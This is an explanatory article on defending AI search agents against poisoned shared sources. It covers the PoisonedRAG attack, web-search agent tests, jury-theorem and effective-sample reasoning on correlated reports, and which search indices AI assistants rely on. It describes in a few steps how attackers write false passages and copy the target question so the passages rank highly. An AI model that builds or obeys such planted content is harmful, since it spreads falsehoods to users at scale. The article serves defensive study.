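# Defending AI agents against shared corrupted sources: source diversity, provenance checks and cross-verification

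## How one corrupted source can mislead many AI agents

AI agents are programs in which a language model works towards a goal in steps, such as running searches, opening documents and acting on what they contain. A model's training stops at some date and leaves out most private or specialised material, so agents look things up, and many of them use the same sources. One false page in such a source can mislead all of them at once. The defences come partly from computer security and search engineering, and partly from the much older habits of journalists and intelligence analysts. Nearly all depend on distinguishing the number of reports that state a claim from the number of separate observations behind those reports.

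In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested how little it takes to plant a falsehood. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first in an invented South Dakota contest, ahead of some real colleagues (who had agreed to this) and some imaginary ones. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were both repeating the ranking as fact, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. The topic was an easy target because his page had almost nothing to compete with. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's trend data for it is a flat line.

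Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to outdo Germain with an article naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool still named him. Germain thinks this happened because more pages carried his claim by then, since the BBC had run his story and several blogs had picked it up, though this is a guess about how the ranking worked. The BBC article called the claim false, so if he is right, the debunking helped the hoax. A search system that matches pages by topic would not distinguish a page denying a claim from one making it. Germain also found serious cases of the same trick, including AI answers about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study.

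Google responded by rewording its spam policy. The earlier version covered content that deceives users or manipulates Search "in order to rank highly"; the current one adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Google may lower an offending site in the results or remove it. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the change to 15 May 2026 and notes that it brings no new rules, and Google calls it a clarification. The BBC's follow-up, relayed in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, found people still using exactly the same technique. The volume of new content is part of the difficulty. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) passes on a recap of a Google event at which the company attributed its many spam updates in 2026 to that volume and said it was using AI to catch more spam.

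### From question to answer

Germain exploited a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using passages fetched when the question is asked, as well as its training. The process has five steps.

1. **Question.** A user asks something, or an agent needs a fact in the middle of a task and writes a query of its own.
2. **Search.** A program called the retriever consults a search index, the stored and ranked copy of web pages or documents from which a search service returns results. A company's private knowledge base can play the same part.
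3. **Ranking.** The retriever gives each text a score for its closeness to the question. In a common design, an encoder turns the question and every text into lists of numbers, and the score measures how alike two lists are. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write this as $S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),f_T(T_i))$, where $Q$ is the question, $T_i$ a text, and $f_Q$ and $f_T$ the two encoders.
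4. **Selection.** The system keeps the $k$ texts with the highest scores, often just five, and discards the rest.
5. **Answer.** The language model receives the question together with those few passages and writes its reply from them.

False content enters before the second step, when someone publishes a page or edits a document and the index copies it. It causes harm in steps three and four. The score measures relevance, and a false statement about a topic is as relevant to it as a true one. Once the false text is among the top few passages, the model has perhaps four others to compare it with, and on an obscure topic none of them may address the point. Retrieval corruption is the general term for false or hostile content among the passages a system retrieves. Researchers call it poisoning when someone plants the content on purpose, but an honest mistake reaches the model the same way.

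### PoisonedRAG, the standard attack

Zou and colleagues turned this weakness into a repeatable attack in a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and researchers now test most defences against it. The attacker can neither read the database nor query the model that answers from it. The attacker picks a question and a false answer (say, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI) and adds a handful of texts to the database. To work, a text must rank among the top $k$ for the question and lead a model to the false answer when the model reads that text alone.

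Zou and colleagues write a separate piece of text for each condition and join the two. They ask GPT-4 for about thirty words that would support the false answer, check that a model gives that answer after reading them, and retry if it doesn't. Two or three requests are usually enough. They copy out the question as the second piece, which secures a high rank, reasoning that no text is more similar to the question than the question itself. An attacker who knows the retriever's inner workings can tune this second piece mathematically, but the gain is small.

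The researchers took 100 questions from each of three standard question sets and planted five corrupted texts for each question. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

| Question set | Genuine texts in the database | Success against Google's PaLM 2 | Range over eight models | Success against a simple agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
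| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 97% | 88–97% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 93–99% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 89–96% | 52% |

The agent in the last column decides for itself what to look up and can search several times before it answers, which helps somewhat.

The size of the database, 2.68 million texts, gives almost no protection against five planted ones, because ranking discards nearly all of it. The number of passages retrieved, $k$, matters more. When $k$ was five, planted texts made up about 96 per cent of what the models read on Natural Questions. The attack succeeds less often when the system retrieves more than five passages, but its success rate was still 41 per cent with fifty, according to Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), who reviewed the original results in *TriShieldRAG*. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025)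 argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber those that carry the correct answer, and presents another attack that needs just one document. That argument can be consistent with the 41 per cent figure, since most of fifty passages on a topic may never mention the fact in question.

In a comparison run that matters more for everyday use than the headline figures, Zou and colleagues planted the thirty-word falsehoods without the copied question that raises their ranking. The attack still succeeded 69 per cent of the time on Natural Questions, 57 per cent on MS-MARCO and 100 per cent on HotpotQA. Much of its success therefore comes from plain false prose on the right subject, which requires no technical trick.

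The models in these tests date from 2023. When Mohanty and colleagues reran the attack with the original planted texts, a different retriever and a panel of Claude, Mistral and Llama models, it succeeded 79 per cent of the time against an undefended system. That is down from 97 per cent, though the different retriever may account for part of the drop.

### Search agents on the open web

In PoisonedRAG, the developer owns the database and can delete a bad text after finding it. The developer of an agent that searches the web can't remove a bad page from the results, because the search company controls the index and the ranking. *SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web. Of 8,933 pages that Google returned near the top for a thousand plausible queries, GPT-4.1 classed 380, or 4.3 per cent, as probable content farms, which are sites that publish shallow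 articles to catch search traffic. The study also put a thousand yes-or-no health questions to a small model, with and without search. Search changed the answer in 46 cases, mostly towards accepting a risky treatment.

The main experiment used 300 test cases, sixty for each of five kinds of harm: misinformation, advertising, bias, dangerous advice and hidden instructions to the model. Each case pairs an innocent question with one unreliable web page, written for that case by a language model. The testers ran a real Google search, took the top five results, and added the unreliable page at the end of the list. They added it only to the agent's first search, so any later searches gave the agent a chance to find better information. Here the attack success rate is the share of runs in which the agent's reply showed the harm the page was meant to cause.

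They tested 17 models, released between December 2024 and October 2025, in three designs. The simplest design searches for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. In the second, the model writes its own queries and may search up to three times. The third, "deep research", splits the question into parts, searches in rounds and checks whether it has enough information before it writes. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, did worst. The bad page succeeded in 90.5 per cent of its runs in the simplest design, 77.8 per cent when it chose its own searches, and 57.4 per cent with deep research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 4.6 per cent when it chose its own searches. Misinformation was the most dangerous category overall.

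These rates vary too widely between models to be a fixed property of search agents, and the newest model tested was a year old by October 2026. The test cases were also selected to be hard, because Dong and colleagues kept only those whose page had misled a small baseline model, Qwen3-8B. They present the rates as a measure of susceptibility, not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in real use.

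Agents became safer mostly by searching more. GPT-4.1-mini tended to stop searching early and was misled about 74 per cent of the time, however many searches it was allowed. When the testers forced it to run three, six or nine searches, the rate fell to 50, 44 and 37 per cent respectively. A warning in the prompt about unreliable websites did little. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the results beforehand roughly halved the rate, although it caught only 44 per cent of the bad pages. The model can therefore identify many unreliable pages when that is its only task, but it still uses them when answering a question. A user would notice little difference. In the design where models choose their own searches, an automated judge scored the replies as slightly more helpful with the bad page present (92.2 out of 100) than without it (91.4).

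### Why a thousand agents can make one error

These experiments measure how often a single system fails. When many agents are in use, it also matters whether they fail together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when multiple systems fail at the same time because they depend on the same thing, as when a main pump and its backup both stop because their shared power line fails.

Suppose a thousand agents each get one question in a hundred wrong. If their errors are independent, about ten agents are wrong on any given question, and comparing answers exposes them. If every error instead comes from a false page in an index they all use, the error rate is the same, but all thousand agents get the same one question in every hundred wrong. Comparing answers can't reveal the error because no agent disagrees, and anyone who treats agreement as a sign of truth will be most confident where all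 the agents are wrong.

A corrupted source can mislead models from different companies together. In PoisonedRAG, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each gave the planted answer on 97 per cent of the Natural Questions targets; if both faced the same hundred questions, they must both have given the planted answer on at least 94. Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect directly in a defence they had built, in which three models from three vendors read the same retrieved passages and vote on the answer. As planted texts replaced more of the passages, agreement among the models reached 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, while the attack succeeded almost 99 per cent of the time. Results from three models may not hold for a thousand agents, but there is no obvious reason why adding voters that read the same passages would help.

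Agents in real use phrase their queries differently, which could bring them different passages but seems to be a weak safeguard. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each target question in five ways before the search, the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the question set and what the attacker knew about the retriever.

Defenders can reduce this risk in five ways. They can spread agents over several search indices, so that one false page reaches only some of them. They can combine retrieved passages using a rule that limits the influence of a few bad ones, which researchers call robust aggregation. They can detect copies, so that twenty pages repeating one press release count as one source. They can check a document's provenance, the record of where and when it originated and how it has changed since. They can also flag claims that have only one origin,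 so that an agent waits for a second, independent origin before acting.

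## When another report is new evidence

All five defences depend on judging how much one more report should count. The theory for this is older than AI and began with the study of juries.

### Condorcet's theorem and its condition

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes. Suppose each member of a group chooses between two answers, one of them right, and picks the right one with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. If the members' errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With $p = 0.6$, the majority in a group of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

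The same reasoning supports asking several AI agents a question and taking the most common answer, but only if their answers are independent. People who vote in secret and never confer can still make the same mistake because something influenced all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of such influences are shared evidence (such as witness reports), shared ways of thinking (such as a common method) and shared conditions (such as heat or noise). Two agents that never exchange a message may still have read the same page, and may run on the same model. If they read the same page and one is wrong, the page is more likely to have been misleading, so the other is more likely to be wrong too. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four meanings of "independent" opinions. Which one applies depends on what caused the opinions, including any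 evidence that everyone saw.

The theorem also implies that a larger group does worse when each member is right less than half the time. If $p = 0.3$, a majority of three is right 22 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven only 8 per cent. Jurors who hear lying witnesses that seem honest may well be in this position. Undefended agents are in it on the questions that a PoisonedRAG attacker targets, so taking a vote among them makes them less accurate on those questions.

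### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how a jury performs when its members share all their evidence. In Condorcet's model the truth influences each vote directly. In theirs the truth produces a body of evidence, and the evidence produces the votes:

$$X \rightarrow E \rightarrow (V_1, V_2, \ldots, V_n)$$

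Here $X$ is the truth (guilty or not guilty), $E$ the evidence, and $V_1$ to $V_n$ the votes of $n$ jurors. To distinguish misleading evidence from jurors' mistakes in interpreting it, Dietrich and List imagine an ideal observer who interprets the evidence as well as anyone could but doesn't know the truth. The evidence is misleading when this observer would reach the wrong verdict, as might happen if the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. In their model, each juror agrees with the ideal observer more often than not.

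To show how votes can depend on each other, they imagine an outsider who knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". The outsider would conclude that the evidence is badly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Condorcet's model doesn't allow this inference, because it assumes that once the truth is known, the first ten votes carry no information about the eleventh.

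As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal observer, so its chance of being right approaches but does not exceed the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one case in ten and each juror interprets it correctly 70 per cent of the time, a single juror is right in 66 per cent of cases, a majority of three in 73 per cent, and a majority of 101 in 90 per cent, after which more jurors add practically nothing. Earlier models of dependence, such as those in which some jurors follow an opinion leader, usually kept Condorcet's conclusion that the majority approaches certainty, but made the approach slower.

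The same limit applies to how much confidence a verdict can justify. Suppose, with the same figures, that guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial and that ten jurors vote unanimously for guilt. The probability of guilt is then 99.98 per cent under Condorcet's assumptions, but just under 90 per cent with shared evidence. If a conviction requires 95 per cent, no jury with shared evidence can reach it. Dietrich and List note that in such a case even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough.

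A thousand agents reading from one index are in much the same position as this jury. Adding agents corrects misreadings but not errors in the page they all read. Only new evidence raises the limit on the group's accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible exception, in which each member produces fresh information, as when several doctors each run their own test for a virus on one patient. Even then, something about the patient's body might spoil every test.

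### How many independent reports a set is worth

Most real reports share some of their causes of error but not all of them. A formula from survey sampling, which later authors trace to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965), turns partial sharing into an effective number of independent reports:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $k$ is the number of reports, and $\rho$ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. $\rho$ is 0 when one report's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 when the errors always move together.

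The formula for $k_{\text{eff}}$ comes from averaging the reports. Let each report's error have variance $v$, a measure of its typical squared size. The average of $k$ independent reports has error variance $v/k$, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. When the errors have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance is $v[1+(k-1)\rho]/k$, because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. Setting this equal to $v/k_{\text{eff}}$ and solving for $k_{\text{eff}}$ gives the formula.

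Ten reports with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are worth $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8 independent reports. As the number of reports grows, this value approaches $1/\rho$, so no number of reports with this correlation is worth more than 2 independent ones.

| Number of reports | Worth at $\rho=0.1$ | Worth at $\rho=0.5$ | Worth at $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
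| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Two reports with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about as much as ten with a correlation of 0.5. In research on expert judgement, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) similarly showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) showed the same for panels of experts, although in some cases the mathematics gives only upper and lower bounds on the equivalent number of independent experts.

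Several papers apply the formula to panels of language models that grade or label material. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the $1/\rho$ ceiling for such panels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping data, measured an average error correlation of 0.36 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, which made the 21 worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt, but even models from different families shared many errors. The panel still did better than any single judge in it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for nine judges from seven families.

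*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes a ratio of raw error variances only if all the judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also describes averages, so it gives only a rough guide to majority votes. Most importantly for poisoning, $\rho$ is an average over ordinary questions, so a panel whose errors seldom coincide on those questions could still fail together on one for which every member retrieves the same false page.

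### A definition of a report that adds nothing

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) extends this theory to systems that can produce new reports with almost no effort. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. In Bara's version, one piece of evidence appears as many reports, which can happen without an attacker. For example, a system might send one document to several agents, or pass one agent's summary to another, and then count their reports as separate evidence.

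Bara contrasts two groups of three analysts who all predict that a firm will default. In one group, the first analyst has read the firm's audited accounts, the second has payment data from its banks, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other group, all three wrote different and detailed arguments from the same credit-rating report. A vote would come out the same in both groups, although the first has three origins and the second has one. (Bara's term for an origin is an "evidence root".)

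In Bara's definition, a new report adds nothing when

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

$\Theta$ (theta) is the fact in question, $R$ the reports already in hand, and $Z$ the new report. The expression $I(\Theta; Z \mid R)$ measures how much, on average, reading $Z$ would reduce uncertainty about $\Theta$ for someone who already has $R$. If it is zero, reading $Z$ won't change the belief of a reader who reasons correctly. The definition takes into account what the reader already has, but not the new report's author, wording or arguments, so the same report can be worthless to one agent and valuable to another.

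A report can be new evidence even if it shares a source with an earlier one, because the two may reveal different parts of what the source knows. Thomas Germain's hot-dog hoax is an example. A blog that repeated his ranking added nothing for someone who had already read his page. The BBC's story about the hoax also came from Germain, but it was highly informative because it disclosed that he had invented the contest.

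If every report in a set derives only from evidence $E$, the reports together contain no more information about the fact than $E$ does. Bara calls this the no-minting principle, and it follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Reports from language models may not meet the condition. A model asked to paraphrase a document may correct an error in it using what it learned in training, and the paraphrase then contains information from a second source.

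### Why the text of two reports is not enough

To apply the definition, a system would have to know how the reports came about. Bara proves that it can't in general learn this from the reports, by comparing two situations that look the same to the system.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and a report about it is correct with probability $p = 0.7$. A second report agrees that the statement is true. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the statement is true remains 0.700. If it is independent and equally reliable, the probability is

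$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09} \approx 0.845$$

The system receives the same two reports in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both. That answer will be wrong by at least half the gap, about 0.072, in one of them. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the same bound then applies to the expected error.

The unavoidable error is modest with two reports but grows with the number of reports. If ten reports agree, the correct probability is still 0.700 if nine are copies, but 0.9998 if all are independent. The best compromise between the two can therefore be wrong by about 0.15.

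The proof assumes that the system has only the reports' content and the reliability of a single report. Bara accepts that similar wording can still be useful evidence of copying. A system that also had data on how often agreeing reports are copies could choose a middle value that is right on average. But an attacker who plants copies changes that frequency, so the middle value would be wrong on exactly the questions where the system needs protection.

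### What repeated readings of one document add

Treating all reports from one origin as a single report is also a mistake. If several agents read a long or confusing document, each may misread something different, and combining their answers removes some of those errors. Bara describes this with two kinds of error. The document differs from the truth by an amount with variance $\sigma^2$, and each agent's reading differs from the document by an amount with variance $\nu^2$. If the reading errors are independent, the average of $m$ readings has an error variance of

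$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{m}$$

More readings shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. If the agents tend to misread the document in the same way, more readings can't remove all of the second term either. With a correlation of $\gamma$ (gamma) between reading errors, the variance can't fall below $\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2$, however many agents read the document.

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The documents were short synthetic memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies, so that the model could not know the answers from its training. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. When Bara gave it only a company's name, it guessed far less accurately than if it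 had always named the average.

Each company had a true revenue, on average 500 units, and the total implied by a memo differed from it by a random amount, typically 50. Each memo was therefore one origin with an accidental error, and each reading was a report with a further error from the model. Bara combined the reports by two methods. A naive method treated every report as independent, while an origin-aware method took into account which reports came from the same memo and gave them less weight. Both produced a range meant to contain the true revenue 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of ranges that actually contain it.

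With one report, the naive method's coverage was 0.940, close to what it should be. With 32 reports from the same memo, coverage fell to 0.263 because the method narrowed its range as if the reports came from 32 separate memos, although the combined estimate had hardly improved. The naive method's actual errors were about 5.5 times as large as it estimated. The origin-aware method's coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

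Bara then kept the number of reports at sixteen and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive method and 0.860 for the origin-aware one. The gap closed steadily as Bara added memos, and with sixteen memos, one for each report, both methods reached 0.927. The naive method's overconfidence therefore came from shared origins rather than the number of reports.

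Even the origin-aware method was somewhat overconfident, because it assumed that errors in different readings of the same memo were independent. Bara estimated their correlation at 0.719, using a separate set of companies, and suggests that it arises from using the same model for every reading. As a result, averaging 32 readings of a memo instead of using one cut the typical error only from about 96 units to 87, whereas independent errors would have brought it down to about 52. Combining one reading from each of 16 memos gave an error of 23.5.

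By these estimates, the memo's own error and the shared part of the reading error together give two reports on one memo a correlation of about 0.81. Under the effective-number formula, 32 reports with that correlation are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. When Bara added the correlation between reading errors to the origin-aware method, the method's coverage rose to between 0.940 and 0.953. Bara decided to test this correction only after the simpler version failed, and so presents it as exploratory.

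The experiment used one small model and one kind of arithmetic problem, so 0.719 and 0.263 can't be assumed to hold for AI agents in general. Agents built on different models would probably share fewer reading errors, as the shopping-data judges did across families, but they would still inherit the document's own error. The memos' errors were also random and moderate, not deliberate, whereas an attacker can make a page as wrong as the attack requires. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false confidence than about poisoning, although the two combine when agents treat repetitions of a planted claim as confirmation.

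### Information from outside the text

A defence must therefore either learn about the reports' origins from something other than their wording, or rely on the wording and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. In a further test, Bara found that the output of a detector that groups reports by similar wording changed a lot with style but hardly at all with the true number of origins.

A system's outside information about reports might cover only the origins each one drew on, or it might include the full chain of who read what. In either case, the system also needs an estimate of how strongly the reports' errors are linked ($\rho$ in the formula) to decide how much weight to give them. Two reports with different recorded origins may still share a cause that nobody recorded, as when two surveys sample the same unusual population. An accurate record of where a claim began doesn't make the claim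 true, and records can also be false. Someone who gains from appearing independent has a reason to hide a common source, and an attacker could fabricate several origins that appear separate.

When a system can't tell how reports are related, Bara recommends combining them conservatively and points to engineering methods that do this for numerical estimates. One of them, covariance intersection, combines measurements without assuming that their errors are independent, and avoids overstating the precision of the result however the errors are correlated.

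A system can be too cautious when reports are independent. In the example of ten agreeing reports, a system that treats them all as copies stays at 0.700 confidence when the evidence justifies 0.9998. If it needs 95 per cent confidence before it acts, it will hold back a true and well-supported claim. A system that assumes independence will act on that claim at once, but it will act just as quickly on a false claim that somebody has copied nine times.

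## How independent the search services behind AI answers are

Spreading agents over several search indices protects them only if the indices really differ, and buying AI products from several companies doesn't guarantee that. A full index of the web is expensive to build and keep current, so many AI companies pay for access to someone else's, and few say publicly whose.

### Who supplies whom

Companies that supply search to AI assistants disclose more about these arrangements than the companies that buy it. Microsoft says in *Grounding at scale*, its June 2026 announcement of a search service for AI agents called Web IQ, that it already supplies web search to most of the world's major AI assistants, though it names only ChatGPT and its own Copilot. Windows Report's *Microsoft Unveils Web IQ AI Grounding Platform Built on Bing Search* (2026) identifies Web IQ's underlying index as that of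 Bing, Microsoft's search engine. OpenAI confirms part of this in its help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. As of August 2026, the page states that ChatGPT may send search queries to Bing without account details, but not from its healthcare workspaces.

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, also runs its own index. It named some customers in March 2025, when it sued News Corp in a dispute over reselling publishers' content. News/Media Alliance's *Wholesaling of Search Indexes* (2025) quotes that complaint and gathers similar evidence from court exhibits and product documentation. The Alliance has a stake in the argument because it represents publishers, who get nothing when a search company resells its copy of their pages, but it cites a document for most of the business links it describes. The Information reports that Meta also buys access to Brave's index and crawls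 the web itself.

In the table below, a link is "confirmed" if the supplier or the customer has stated it, "reported" if the press or another third party has, and "inferred" if outsiders worked it out from how the product behaves.

| Assistant | Index | Status | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Bing | Confirmed | June 2026, Microsoft |
| ChatGPT | Bing | Confirmed | June 2026, Microsoft; August 2026, OpenAI |
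| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own | Reported; its share is inferred | July to September 2026, search consultants |
| ChatGPT | Google, through scraping companies | Inferred | July 2025 to September 2026, outside tests |
| Gemini | Google | Confirmed | August 2025, Google's product documentation |
| Perplexity | Brave | Confirmed | March 2025, Brave's complaint |
| Perplexity | Google | Reported | August 2025, News/Media Alliance |
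| Mistral | Brave | Confirmed | March 2025, Brave's complaint |
| Meta AI | Google | Reported | August 2024, an OpenAI email shown in court |
| Meta AI | Google and Bing | Reported | April 2024, an interview with Mark Zuckerberg |
| Meta AI | Brave, and Meta's own crawl | Reported | Undated, The Information |
| Claude | Not identified | None | August 2025, News/Media Alliance calls it unclear |

Several of these links are more than a year old, and a company can change supplier without announcing it. Still, the only outside suppliers are Google, Microsoft and Brave. A firm that asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI the same question to get three separate checks might be consulting Bing three times. Microsoft's larger claim, about "most" assistants, can't fill the gaps in the table, because the company has an interest in reporting a large number and doesn't list the customers.

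### What ChatGPT searches

Outsiders have studied ChatGPT's sources more closely than any other assistant's, and the evidence about which search services it uses has kept changing. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT live web access that year through a feature called "Browse with Bing". In July 2025 Abhishek Iyer tested whether ChatGPT also used Google. He invented a word, put it on a page that no other page linked to, and submitted the page only to Google. ChatGPT recognized the word almost as soon as Google had indexed the page, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2025). At the time, OpenAI's documentation mentioned Bing and Shopify but not Google, as PPC Land pointed out.

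Better evidence appeared in 2026, when the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to users' browsers included a label for the channel behind each search result. Peec AI's *ChatGPT has its own search index* lists four labels seen between 21 May and 21 July, none of which was Bing. One was Labrador, OpenAI's own index. The others were Bright, Oxylabs and SERP, which Peec AI identifies as channels for scraped search results, which a program copies from a search engine's public pages.

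ChatGPT's mix of search sources depends on the type of account and the question. Resoneo (2026), a French search consultancy, found that in the quick-answer mode on free accounts, every result for questions about stable facts, local businesses and products came from Labrador. For questions whose answer changes within the day, such as a match score, half came from scraped Google results. In the slower "thinking" modes, Search Engine Land reports that 74.7 per cent of results on free accounts came from Labrador and 3.1 per cent from Google's ordinary web results, while on paid accounts 75.3 per cent came from scraped Google and the rest from Labrador. Pairing ChatGPT with Gemini to get a second index would therefore work fairly well on a free account, but on a paid one both would draw mostly on Google.

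Resoneo and Peec AI both sell services to companies that want to appear in search results or AI answers, and Search Engine Journal notes that Resoneo's data came from only 1,249 answers. But Peec AI also has evidence that doesn't depend on the labels. Peec AI's *Where ChatGPT search results come from* reports that the company's product chief chose a website with no visitors from search, asked only ChatGPT about it on certain days, and saw a spike on those days in Google's own traffic tool.

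The missing Bing label is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it supplies ChatGPT. Peec AI saw Bing mainly in ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, and OpenAI's own statement about Bing concerns business and university accounts, so the consultants may have mostly examined uses of ChatGPT that rely little on Bing. A label also identifies only the channel that delivered a result, and that channel may get its results from another supplier.

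OpenAI doesn't expect to stop relying on outside search providers soon. According to Peec AI's summary of testimony in the US antitrust case against Google, an OpenAI witness said the company aimed to answer 80 per cent of queries from its own index. The witness said that even with full access to Google's data, OpenAI would need at least five years to learn whether it could reach 100 per cent.

### Fewer ways to buy raw results

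Developers who build their own agents have lost one of the main independent sources of search results. Bing used to sell its raw results through an application programming interface (API), which let other programs request them directly. Microsoft retired the Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025, after giving developers about ninety days' notice. The headline of Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026* has the wrong year. Existing customers lost access too, although large ones such as the search engine DuckDuckGo reportedly kept it, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025).

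Microsoft directed everyone else to Grounding with Bing Search, which feeds web results to AI agents on its Azure cloud platform. PPC Land calculated that the new service costs 40 to 483 per cent more than the old one, and described the change as a move from raw data to search results that an AI system has already processed. Losing the raw data may matter more to a defender than the price, because robust aggregation and copy detection need the separate passages, and a developer who receives a finished answer can't apply either.

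Price still limits how many search indices a developer can use. In August 2025, News/Media Alliance said Google charged $35 per thousand requests to connect a model to its search results. At that rate, a million searches cost $35,000, and a developer who adds a second index pays for it separately.

Scraping is the usual way around both problems, but its legality is uncertain. In December 2025, Google sued SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results. If such suits succeed, agents that now reach Google's index through scrapers will need another source, and there are few. One new index, Labrador, adds diversity only for people who use OpenAI's products. In Europe, the search companies Ecosia and Qwant have set up a joint index called Staan, partly to reduce their dependence on Google and Microsoft.

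### How much the cited pages overlap

Since supply contracts are mostly private, researchers have compared the pages that AI products cite. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items in both lists together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. If two products each cite ten pages and share five, the two lists hold fifteen different pages and the overlap is $5/15$, or 0.33. If they share only one page, the overlap is $1/19$, or about 0.05.

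Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, put fifteen questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity and compared the pages they cited on 6 June 2026. All four products cited pages for ten of the questions, giving sixty comparisons between pairs of products. The mean overlap was 0.0072, and in 86.7 per cent of comparisons the two products had no page in common. No two products shared a page among their first five citations. Lists of the same lengths drawn at random from all the pages cited for a question would have overlapped by 0.127 on average, so different list lengths can't explain the low overlap.

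All fifteen questions were about software for measuring a company's visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's own company sells. He acknowledges the conflict of interest and warns against applying the rates to other subjects. But data from a larger audit with more ordinary questions show similarly little overlap. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Adding up the number of distinct pages each product cited gives 27,264, only 998 more than the 26,266 distinct pages in the whole collection. At least 96 per cent of the pages were therefore cited by only one product, almost exactly Tannenbaum's figure.

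The products overlapped more in the websites they cited than in the individual pages. Their separate counts add up to 11,369 sites, but the collection contains only 7,675, so the products often cited different pages from the same site. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a thousand questions of the form "rank the best smartphones" to compare the sites each AI system cited with those in Google's top ten results. Average overlap was 4.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 11.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2 per cent for Perplexity's Sonar Pro.

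### Why different citations can come from one index

These figures don't prove that the products search independently. Chen and colleagues ran Gemini with Google Search switched on, so its pages came from Google, yet it overlapped with Google's top ten less than Claude or Perplexity did. Other audits contain similar cases, in which the two systems being compared shared a supplier or were even the same product.

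| Comparison | What the two sides share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Google's top ten | Google's search | 11.1% of sites |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | Microsoft says it supplies both | 0.3% of pages, 1.8% of sites |
| Google's AI Overviews, two months apart | The same product | 18% of pages |
| Google's AI answers in Chinese and in English | The same company's search | 3.4% of sites |

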